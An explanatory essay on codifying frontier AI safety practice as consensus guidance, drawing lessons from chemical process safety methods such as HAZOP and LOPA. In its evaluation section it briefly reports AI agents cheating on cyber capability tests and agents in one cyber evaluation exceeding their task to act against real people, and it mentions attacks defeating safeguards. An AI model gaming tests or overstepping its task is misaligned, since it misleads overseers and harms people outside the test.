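# Whether consensus engineering guidance can codify an immature science of AI safety

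## What consensus guidance is and what remains unsettled in AI safety

Consensus guidance is a technical document that experts from several organisations agree on and publish for voluntary use. Engineers in hazardous industries have written such guidance for decades. A firm that stores chlorine, for example, can use a guideline to compare how its plant deals with leaks with what competent firms do. Codifying a practice means writing it down as what competent organisations should do. Since about 2023, AI companies, governments and standards bodies have been codifying safety practices for frontier models, which are the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. It is uncertain whether they can do this well, because much of the underlying science is immature.

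The chemical industry is a useful comparison because companies there used safety methods on working plants before consensus reference works described them. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-funded body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), has over 300 members and sponsors reference works on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle hazardous materials. The methods they describe include HAZOP, a team search for dangerous deviations in a plant design, and LOPA, an estimate of how often an accident gets past every safeguard.

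AI developers are inventing safety practices and writing guidance for them at about the same time. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines for the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that it thinks developers should prepare before continuing certain training runs. The company expected the guidelines to change as it learned more, and was already working on a framework to codify them.

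Premature codification means codifying a practice before there is good evidence that it works, or of where it fails. The fear is entrenchment, in which laws, contracts, tools and habits come to depend on the practice and make it hard to replace even when most specialists know of something better.

### From company practice to regulation

Safety documents form a rough ladder, and each rung generally binds a firm more tightly than the one below.

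| Document | Who writes it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | One company, for its own staff | The company's managers |
| Guideline | Experts from several organisations, often through an industry body or a government institute | Nobody directly, though customers, insurers or courts may ask whether a firm followed it |
| Recommended practice | A similar group, once it prefers one way of doing the job | The same people, with a firmer text to point to |
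| Formal standard | A committee of a recognised standards body, under fixed rules | Certifiers and customers, or a regulator where a law refers to the standard |
| Regulation | A legislature or a public agency | A regulator or a court, usually with penalties |

Guidelines tend to cover several methods and their uses, rather than a single preferred method as in a recommended practice. The distinction is not strict, and organisations use the two names loosely.

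The least formal guidance is voluntary. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies for their frontier models, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published policies by December 2025, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA. Formal standards take longer. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, reports that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18, 24 or 36 months to produce a standard. Legislators have nonetheless already acted. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes three legal frameworks that require developers to plan for the risks of models they use in-house: California's Transparency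 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

Governments often refer to a standard in legislation, which, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, in effect turns a voluntary document into a legal duty. The EU's approach is milder. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Drafters of voluntary guidelines therefore cannot count on them staying voluntary, and should probably write them with that in mind.

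The UK's AI Security Institute has technical expertise and tests frontier models before release, but it relies on companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to hand models over (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of a power of access and a power to stop.

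### What counts as consensus

In standards work, "consensus" has a technical meaning that is weaker than the everyday one. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) reproduces the ISO/IEC definition, which is general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the concerned interests. The process must try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

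The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, asks for substantial agreement among the parties whom a standard directly and materially affects. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, a page on how laser-safety standards are made, quotes ANSI's explanation that this means "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity". The committee must consider every objection and try to resolve it. ANSI's procedural rules (2025) also open participation to all materially interested parties, forbid undue financial barriers and allow any of those parties to appeal.

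Suppose a committee of twenty is drafting a standard for testing AI models, and three members object that the test misses an important kind of attack. The other seventeen hear them out, reply, fail to persuade them, and approve the text. This can be a proper consensus even though the three may be right. Consensus is useful evidence that most of the affected parties can live with a document, but much weaker evidence that the practice prevents harm. This difference in evidence is small for a method with a long record in industrial plants and much larger for one devised last year.

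Many AI documents labeled "best practice" do not meet the formal definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, based its 2024 *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms, and promised to reflect outside feedback where possible. The document may be good engineering, but it reflects agreement among developers and should not be read as the settled view of everyone with a stake.

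### The basic terms, and what is still open

A hypothetical case can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A criminal with little technical skill uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's computers and write the code for an attack, then locks the patient records and demands a ransom.

That story is a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm with an AI system and by what steps. It is hard to know which stories belong on the list and how likely each one is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and found little past experience to draw on. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that drew the most public attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the worst. Companies' own safety frameworks also focus more on what a model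 can do than on how a firm deploys it and what a user can connect it to. Deployment and connections matter a great deal for the hospital, because a model with live internet access and hacking tools is a different hazard from the same model in a plain chat window.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might build a simulated hospital network and count how often the model breaks in. Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability during the test, for instance by giving it better tools, more attempts or a longer run. Without it, a low score may only reflect too little effort by the tester. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports two results from 2026 that are reasons for caution about codifying a test. When the institute's researchers raised the cap on computing power in evaluations of AI agents, both the measured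 capability and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier changed. In July, the institute reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so even a pass may not show the capability it appears to show. Ziosi and colleagues also find no consensus on how to infer real-world effects from capability tests.

Procedures for running tests safely are also changing. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A cyber testing guideline finished that spring would probably have needed revision by October.

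A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. One example is a filter that recognises a criminal's request and blocks the answer. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* deals with this type of safeguard, which is meant to prevent misuse. How well safeguards withstand attacks is still unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. They also review "machine unlearning", a family of methods for removing harmful abilities from a trained model. These methods suppress the abilities in most situations, but a determined user can restore them, for example by fine-tuning (training the model a little further). In October 2026, the AI Security Institute found a similar limit in freely downloadable protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous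 material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning.

A threshold is a level of capability, computing power or risk at which a developer must take stronger precautions. For example, if a model can complete the whole hospital attack unaided, the company releases it only to vetted security teams. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described a good threshold as one based on specific, testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. It also acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young for such observations to catch every identified risk reliably. A threshold's reliability depends on the test used to check it, and three years later the tests still have the problems just described.

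Some of the unsettled problems can be addressed without new science. Ziosi and colleagues class the validity of capability tests, the effectiveness of safeguards and the durability of unlearning as problems that lack scientific or technical consensus. They treat others as failures to carry out what people already broadly agree on, such as including foreseeable misuse when planning, or being open about how a company decides to use a new model internally. In a further group, established risk management fits frontier AI badly. This sorting is their judgement, and particular entries are open to dispute. The distinction matters to a drafting committee because a guideline could get firms to do what they already accept in principle, but it cannot supply a valid test that nobody has.

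### Who writes AI safety guidance

Six bodies or groups of bodies matter most at present.

- The Frontier Model Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on industry practice; it describes *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its report on testing for dangerous capabilities, as a snapshot.
- The US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It develops guidelines, helps industry with voluntary standards and evaluates models, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft about measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system.
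- The UK AI Security Institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members and completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, as the British institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
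- The European Union has its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and has delegated the detailed standards under the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC.
- ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards through a joint committee; their existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task.

The output of these bodies overlaps a good deal. In 2025, people whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said they were overwhelmed by the number of documents. The newer bodies work faster and closer to developers than ISO and IEC do, but ISO and IEC have the formal procedures and the recognition among governments.

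### Codify now, wait, or codify only procedures and disclosure

Prompted by California's experience with SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that policymakers who respond too early risk entrenching ineffective policies, while those who delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. There are three broad answers to this dilemma.

The first approach is to codify now. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for shared global standards, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) makes a more specific proposal, for a process like those of ISO or NIST in which experts from industry, academia and government would agree on a taxonomy of "precursory capabilities". These would give evaluators something clearer to test for than today's capability thresholds.

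Another answer is to wait for better evidence, though hardly anyone proposes delaying every kind of guidance at once. Roberts and Ziosi would have the traditional standards bodies keep to well-established "trailing-edge" issues and leave the "leading-edge" technical ones to industry consortia and government institutes, which can revise their work quickly. Formal standards on those newer issues would wait while less formal guidance went ahead. Their case study was fairness in language models, so applying the advice to cyberattacks or loss of control is an extrapolation. Waiting is also risky. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

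The remaining option is to codify only procedures and disclosure, which is roughly what California did. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have the power to check their claims. The law does not require any particular test or safeguard, and Singer and colleagues expect the disclosures to provide evidence for later policy. This approach still requires some technical judgement, because California must decide how detailed a company's safety framework has to be and how officials should triage the incident information they receive.

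## How chemical safety methods became guidance

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI used HAZOP for about ten years before anyone published a description of it, and for thirteen before a trade association issued a guide. Companies also used LOPA in-house before CCPS wrote it up, though for a shorter time. Nobody, however, had a reliable way to size emergency vents on chemical reactors for the worst cases, so a group of companies paid for experiments and then wrote the manual.

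| Method | Start | First shared guidance | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 1964, on the design of an ICI phenol plant | 1977, guide from the Chemical Industries Association | 13 years |
| LOPA | 1990s, inside several companies | 2001, CCPS book | Up to about 10 years |
| Vent sizing for runaway reactions | 1976, start of joint research | 1985–86, release of results; 1993, manual | 9 to 17 years |

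These intervals measure use, which is weaker evidence than testing. Engineers can use a method for decades without checking whether two competent teams would get the same answer from it, and in chemical engineering those checks came late.

### HAZOP at ICI

In the 1960s ICI was scaling up its plants quickly, and some of them worked badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. ICI had also concluded that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who was in the team, according to *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence. The company asked its experts in method study, a discipline that breaks a job into steps and questions each one, to devise a formal technique.

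The first study was of a phenol plant. *Safety first* (2016), an article from the Society of Chemical Industry, reports that a team of three met three days a week for four months to go through the design, or roughly 150 person-days. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, credits the idea to Ken Gee, an ICI production manager, and reports that the exercise found many hazards and operating problems that the company would otherwise have missed. Crawley gives more of the credit to Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell, who ran a trial of the fully developed method on a boiler plant in 1968. HAZOP's start can therefore be dated to the phenol plant study in 1964 or the boiler plant trial in 1968.

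Turney (2014) notes in *Flixborough* that HAZOP was a well-established part of designing new plants at ICI by 1974. In June of that year, an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England killed 28 people. Soon afterwards, ICI tutors taught the first HAZOP course for outsiders, which was fully booked. The *HAZOP* entry in Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering encyclopedia, traces the method's publication from a 1974 paper by Lawley through a 1976 guide by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI and the Chemical Industries Association guide of 1977 to the international standard IEC 61882 in 2001. Some later accounts, including Mocellin (2022) in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, date HAZOP from the 1970s, when it was published, although it was first used earlier.

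Lihou (1990) traces the association's guide to the report by Knowlton and Shipley, so the first shared guidance on HAZOP was largely one company's manual. Lihou, who led studies for clients in the chemical, offshore and water industries, also found that practice had already moved some way from the guide. CCPS included HAZOP in its *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures* in 1985, 21 years after the phenol study, and the formal standard came 37 years after the study. The International Electrotechnical Commission revised the standard in 2016, and the changes matched what good process firms were already doing, according to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017).

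### One line of a HAZOP study

A HAZOP team works from detailed drawings of the plant. It usually includes people who design, operate and maintain the process, with a facilitator to lead the discussion and a scribe to record it. The team pairs a physical quantity such as flow, level or pressure with a guide word such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", and asks what could cause that deviation. The example below is a made-up line from a study of a petrol depot.

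| Element | What the team does | Entry for this line |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Picks one section of the plant | The line from the jetty to a petrol tank, and the tank |
| Design intent | States what that section should do | Fill the tank from a ship to its normal maximum level, then stop |
| Guide word | Applies it to a quantity to get a deviation | "More" with "level": the petrol rises too high |
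| Cause | Asks what could produce the deviation | The level gauge sticks, so the operator thinks there is still room |
| Consequence | Follows the event through as if nothing stopped it | Petrol overflows, a vapour cloud spreads and something ignites it |
| Safeguard | Lists what already stands in the way | A separate high-level alarm, which tells the operator to stop the transfer |
| Action | Assigns any further work to a named person | The instrument engineer will assess an automatic shut-off with its own sensor |

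The team then moves to the next guide word, and when it runs out of sensible deviations, it moves to the next node. The study of a large plant can produce hundreds of actions. Crawley thinks that supplying answers discourages the team, so the facilitator should not do it, even after seeing the same accident elsewhere. The facilitator also has to notice when an engineer frowns but says nothing, and to stop the meeting when the team tires, which can happen within five minutes.

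A published guide was available in the 1980s, but the written procedure conveyed little of that skill. Crawley writes that many chairs had only a few days' exposure to the method and read out combinations of words mechanically. Some teams applied every guide word even where the deviation was meaningless. Others treated a batch process, which runs in separate steps, as though it ran continuously, and so missed hazards. Some people also felt that once a team had held the meetings, it didn't need to write up the study or follow through on the actions.

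The Institution of Chemical Engineers responded with a fuller guide in 2000, which set out the roles of the facilitator, scribe and team members and a consistent way of recording the results. A 2008 revision covered computer-controlled processes, and a 2015 revision dealt with human factors after a fatal accident on a batch process. The three editions took about 2,000 hours in all, or roughly one person's working year, which is modest for a guide to a method that people already understood. By 2018 its authors felt unable to keep it current.

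### LOPA and its arithmetic

A team using HAZOP produces a list of ways things can go wrong, but the list doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough. Teams use LOPA to check that with a rough calculation. Several chemical companies devised their own versions of LOPA in the 1990s, though the exact starting date is unclear because the early work was internal. CCPS published *Layer of Protection Analysis: Simplified Process Risk Assessment* in 2001.

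The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, often from a HAZOP record, and estimates how often the cause occurs. This is the initiating frequency. The analyst then lists the independent protection layers, which are safeguards that work whatever caused the accident sequence and whether or not other safeguards have failed. Each has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. The accident frequency is then:

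**accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …**

where PFD₁ is the first layer's probability of failure on demand, PFD₂ the second layer's, and so on.

Suppose the gauge on the petrol tank sticks during filling once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to act on the separate alarm one time in ten, and an automatic trip, which closes the inlet valve, fails one time in a hundred. The tank would then overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

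The analyst compares this figure with a target. In a process safety conference paper, Chambers says this comparison ends a first pass, and that the analyst then documents the study and stops if the accident is no more frequent than the target. Otherwise, the company considers further protection. With a target of 1 in 100,000 a year, the tank accident is ten times too frequent. The company could add another independent layer that fails no more than one time in ten, or improve the trip so that it fails one time in a thousand.

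Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers are independent. If the alarm takes its reading from the stuck gauge, it will stay silent every time this accident begins. Its probability of failure is then 1, and the overflow frequency rises to once in 1,000 years. If the trip uses the same gauge too, there is no protection left, and the tank overflows once in ten years. The plant's equipment list would be the same in all three cases.

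Many analysts also multiply by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that the vapour ignites or that somebody is standing nearby. These turn the frequency of an overflow into the frequency of a death, and each one needs its own justification.

CCPS published tables of equipment reliability data in 1989, but it did not publish failure data specifically for LOPA until 2015, fourteen years after the book on the method. That volume, *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers in Layer of Protection Analysis*, pairs suggested values with the conditions a safeguard should meet before an analyst uses them. For most of those fourteen years, a company that followed the published method correctly might still have had to find its own inputs.

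### Bhopal and the founding of CCPS

CCPS was founded because of the Bhopal disaster. Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, causing the release of a cloud of toxic gas. CCPS (2026) puts the toll at more than 3,000 deaths and over 100,000 injuries. In February 1985 industry leaders asked AIChE to lead a joint effort against catastrophic accidents, and its council approved the new centre on 23 March. The centre had 39 charter members. Its first book, the *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*, came out within the year in a looseleaf binder, according to *Center for Chemical Process Safety Marks 30 Years* (2015), an article in AIChE's magazine, CEP.

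A new organisation can produce a technical guideline in under a year if the techniques it describes are already in use. Scott Berger, who directed CCPS from 2002 to 2014, told the magazine that companies had practised process safety before the 1980s, but not consistently or reliably. The industry mostly lacked reference material and wide adoption. CCPS could have subcommittees of engineers from its member companies collect techniques that some firms already used and share them with the rest.

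An early CCPS paper, *Guidelines for technical management of chemical process safety*, explains that the centre also set up a programme on management commitment because improvements in process technology alone would not prevent another Bhopal.

### Experiments before guidance

A chemical reactor needs an emergency vent in case the reaction runs away, meaning it produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. When the vent opens, the pressure drops and the hot liquid can froth up, so that a mixture of liquid and vapour rushes out instead of vapour alone. Engineers call this two-phase flow. A vent large enough for vapour may be too small for the mixture, and the reactor may burst even though the vent opened on time.

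In 1976, 29 companies formed the Design Institute for Emergency Relief Systems (DIERS) to study the problem. They spent $1.6 million (AIChE, *About DIERS*) researching when liquid and vapour leave the vessel together, how the mixture flows, and which sizing methods apply. They finished in 1984 and released the results in 1985 and 1986, according to a presentation by Doup, who chairs the institute's technical programme. The results included methods for predicting this two-phase venting and for sizing the vent (DIERS, 2025).

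AIChE published the 576-page project manual, *Emergency Relief System Design Using DIERS Technology*, later still, in 1993. The US workplace safety regulator has since recognised AIChE's publications on two-phase flow as examples of good engineering practice, which gives them some legal weight.

DIERS is probably a closer precedent for AI safety than HAZOP is. The companies shared a technical question that none of them could answer from experience, and they researched it for eight years before releasing their results. They could also test a predicted vent size by measuring pressure and flow in a vessel, an advantage that many AI evaluators lack. Other chemical engineering guidance grew out of plant experience, including the limits for hydrogen attack on steel.

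### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Long use had made these methods familiar but had not shown how closely different teams' results would match. Between 1998 and 2001, a European project called ASSURANCE tested this by having seven teams analyse the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the UK regulator. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a truck loading station.

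Every team had the same documents, one chance to visit and answers to the same questions. The teams used different methods to look for hazards, including HAZOP, and then estimated the risks. Six teams calculated how often accidents would happen, and the seventh counted how many independent failures had to coincide for one to occur.

The calculated frequencies differed enormously. The coordinators then removed some obvious sources of disagreement by giving every team the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and asked them to recalculate. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the eleven events.

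| Event | Spread at first | Spread with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture or disconnection at the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Rupture or disconnection at the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For pipes, much of the initial disagreement was about what the teams were analysing. Estimates of the relevant length of one feed pipe ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. Some teams allowed for equipment standing idle part of the time, and others didn't. Teams also used different databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same one.

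Common assumptions helped less with the loading arms. For the truck arm, one team split the accident into four possible causes, such as the truck moving off by accident or a faulty connection. Published data existed for only one of the four. The team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Apart from this case, Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as a factor of ten to a hundred, but this understates the spread in their own figures. The spread for the truck's tank grew after the recalculation, because one team's estimate rose more than six-hundredfold.

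The teams also disagreed about how far the harm would reach. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed damage to 40 per cent of the roof. For the rupture of a pressurised tank in unfavourable weather, the distance at which the gas would kill one person in a hundred was 570 metres by one calculation and 3,800 metres by another. A local authority deciding where to allow houses would get very different advice from different teams.

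The teams agreed much more closely on what to worry about. Every team found the most important hazards, although their detailed scenarios differed. The six that calculated frequencies nearly agreed on which accidents were most likely, and all six ranked a truck's tank rupturing among the least likely. Counting barriers could produce a completely different ranking, because it treats weak and strong barriers as equal.

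The exercise probably overstated how much analysts disagree in ordinary practice, where they normally have more help from the plant's own staff. It also could not show who was right, since nobody knew the true frequencies. Still, such disagreement is a serious problem for any guideline that compares a calculated risk with a numerical target. In the petrol tank example, the verdict depended on a factor of ten. Even after the ASSURANCE teams adopted common assumptions, their estimates fell within a factor of ten of one another for only one of the eleven events. Analysts may not notice the problem in their own work. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which the teams' stated margins of error were much narrower than the differences between teams.

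On this evidence, a drafting committee could reasonably have codified how to search for hazards and rank them. It would have needed common definitions and data before codifying a pass mark.

### Fifteen LOPA studies after Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, and the vapour exploded. A task group of regulators and companies suggested that fuel depots use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable their overfill protection had to be. Companies sent their studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK regulator, and its laboratory examined fifteen of them. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) tabulates data from all fifteen and examines seven in detail. The reviewers worked only from the paperwork, so they may have misjudged some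 sites.

None of the fifteen studies explained how the analysts had found all the events that could start an overflow. Only one included a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the conclusion changes when an input does. Analysts often took a failure probability of 0.1 from a standard for both the alarm hardware and the operator's response, without evidence from the site. Many studies failed to show that their protection layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one layer.

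One company, Company G in the review, counted failure of its automatic tank gauge as a cause of overfilling and then took credit for the alarms on the same gauge as protection. It also multiplied its risk estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together reduced the estimate to a tenth. The reviewers thought neither factor belonged in a LOPA.

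The total frequency of initiating events ranged from about 0.0002 a year in one study to nearly 12 a year in another. The sites differed in equipment and in how often they received fuel, so this range doesn't measure disagreement between analysts as the ammonia results do. But real differences between depots are unlikely to explain all of a 50,000-fold gap. Yet in nine of the fifteen studies, at least one layer has a failure probability of exactly 0.19, which looks more like the result of a shared template or consultant than nine separate measurements.

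The studies' recommendations were better than their calculations. Eleven proposed a new shut-off system of certified reliability or an upgrade to one, which the reviewers considered a good position given the problems they had found. Three concluded that the existing protection already met the target. LOPA may have been useful mainly because it made companies look at a weak arrangement, in which a busy operator had to notice an alarm and stop a ship's pumps in time. The review did not cover whether the companies installed the new systems.

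Eight years after CCPS published LOPA, Chambers and colleagues warned that the method looks easier than it is, and called for better training, guidance and data. HSE also asked the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body, to chair a group that would standardise LOPA for this type of depot. The task group's 2007 report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, contained an example of a LOPA for an overfill. A later report with the same title has an appendix of more than forty pages on applying LOPA to the overflow of a storage tank. Ordinary users had needed a much more specific guide before they could apply the general method consistently, and the regulator learned this by collecting and reading real studies.

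### Whether the guidance reduced accidents

Trevor Kletz was a safety adviser at ICI from 1968 until he retired in 1982. Flavell-While reports that the company's fatal accident rate fell over those years from 7 to 2.5 deaths per 100 million working hours. Process hazards such as fires and explosions accounted for 4 of the original 7 and almost none of the later 2.5.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it covers one company and has no comparison group. Kletz points out in *Safety Newsletter Introduction* that ICI's rate had been getting worse for ten years before 1968. Part of the fall may therefore have been a return to normal after a bad run. During the same period, Kletz also circulated accident reports, held weekly discussions of incidents and set numerical safety targets, and nobody can separate the effect of HAZOP from the effects of these. The period also ended before CCPS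 existed. At best, the figures support what ICI's engineers did in their own plants, but they don't show what happens when other firms follow a written guide.

Evidence that the guidance itself improved safety is weaker. "There is no doubt that CCPS has saved lives," the consultant Steven Arendt told AIChE's magazine in 2015, but the article includes no accident figures to support this. Mocellin observes that the number of accidents has stayed roughly constant since 1980 and takes this as a sign of growing commitment to safety. A constant number of accidents is an improvement only if the industry has grown, and even then better equipment, tighter regulation or the closure of old plants could explain the improvement.

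HAZOP has found real problems in individual cases. Crawley describes studies for the Clyde oil platform in the 1980s that led engineers to change the device that separates gas from drilling mud and the pipework that diverts gas away from the rig. He argues that the same changes could have reduced the damage on Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, though he advocates the method and is judging in hindsight. HAZOP can also miss problems. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a study of a fertiliser plant that an experienced team carried out with independent review. The team produced 436 actions but missed a design requirement to cut off a gas supply valve during a shutdown, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

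Leveson devised a rival method, so she has a stake in the comparison. She acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist and that most published ones have methodological weaknesses. Her broader objection is that HAZOP and its contemporaries come from a time when accidents mostly began with a broken part or an abnormal operating condition. In the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, the protective devices worked as intended, but the design was wrong. Dennis Hendershot, a CCPS consultant, argued nearly the opposite in 2015, saying that engineers already had the tools they needed and had to use them everywhere, all the time. The two positions call for different guidance, and the accident record is too poor to show which is right.

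## Testing whether a practice is ready to be codified

HAZOP had been in use for thirteen years when the chemical industry published a guide to it. Hardly any safety practice for frontier models is that old, so a committee that required a similar record would write very little before the 2030s. It needs other ways to tell whether a practice is ready, and five questions cover most of what it should check.

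| Question | Evidence for a yes | What to leave out if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do independent teams get similar results? | Several teams apply the practice to the same case without conferring | Any pass mark |
| Is there a known link to fewer or smaller harms? | Accident records, field trials, or experiments on realistic systems | Any claim that a firm which follows the document is safer |
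| Are the conditions of failure known? | Published failures, and deliberate attempts to break the practice | Uses that nobody has tried |
| Is there a record of use? | Reports from organisations other than the inventor | A general recommendation, until some firms have run a trial |
| Does the practice change more slowly than a committee can revise the document? | How often practitioners change their method, set against the time a revision takes | The detailed method; the document can state its purpose instead |

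A practice can be ready to codify even if the answer to some of the five questions is no. When the industry's HAZOP guide came out in 1977, the method had a long record of use and was changing slowly, but nobody had compared several teams on one plant, and the evidence that it prevented accidents came from a single company. Those gaps mattered less than they might have because a HAZOP team produces a list of things to fix, which can be useful even if another team's list would differ. Vent sizing had almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The method was new to most firms when DIERS released it, but engineers could check its predictions against measured pressures and flows. The five questions themselves have no track record, so a committee should use them to organise its discussion rather than to calculate a score.

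The questions on agreement, harm and revision resemble the conditions for a science of evaluation that *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws from other fields. Instruments should give consistent results, the results should hold outside the test, and researchers should keep refining what they measure. Early thermometers, for example, gave inconsistent readings until engineers found a reliable liquid for them.

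Consistency alone doesn't show that a practice is ready to be codified. The car industry at first blamed crashes on drivers and responded with driving lessons and licences. Accidents kept rising, and attention moved to seatbelts and how well cars protect their occupants. In Europe, it later extended to pedestrians and cyclists. A guideline from the early period could have produced perfectly consistent driving tests without mentioning seatbelts.

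AI evaluations are weak at linking their results to harm. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10 per cent considered the wider context. The conditions under which a system fails are also hard to find before release. In medicine, reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. A committee without similar incident reports will often have to conclude that a practice is not yet ready to be codified.

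### Three classes of open problem

Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems in frontier AI risk management into three kinds: a lack of scientific consensus, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to implement what people already agree on. Only the last kind is ready for ordinary guidance.

Where there is no scientific consensus, a committee would have to choose among competing methods. If it chose one method of inferring real-world harm from a capability test, firms would adopt that method and collect less evidence about the others, even though the committee's vote would not show that the method works. A research protocol or a list of the competing methods and their known weaknesses would be more useful.

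AI safety practice can conflict with established risk management from the first step. Product-safety standards begin with a product's intended use and likely users. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses, and company frameworks have tended to start from dangerous capabilities instead. Existing standards also differ on what "risk" means. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. If AI specialists codified their own approach alone, a firm that followed their guideline could depart from the standard its auditors use. Before a practice is codified, people from both fields have to decide which approach should change where the two conflict.

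A committee can address failures of implementation without having to discover anything. For example, developers should look beyond a model's intended uses to foreseeable misuse, but most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A guideline can include a template for doing so and specify who should fill it in.

There is some evidence that templates change what people do. Model Cards are short standard documents that describe an AI model, and their template includes a place for results broken down by demographic group. Weidinger and colleagues credit the template with spreading such testing across the field. However, they give no figures, and Ziosi and colleagues describe adoption of such documents as uneven.

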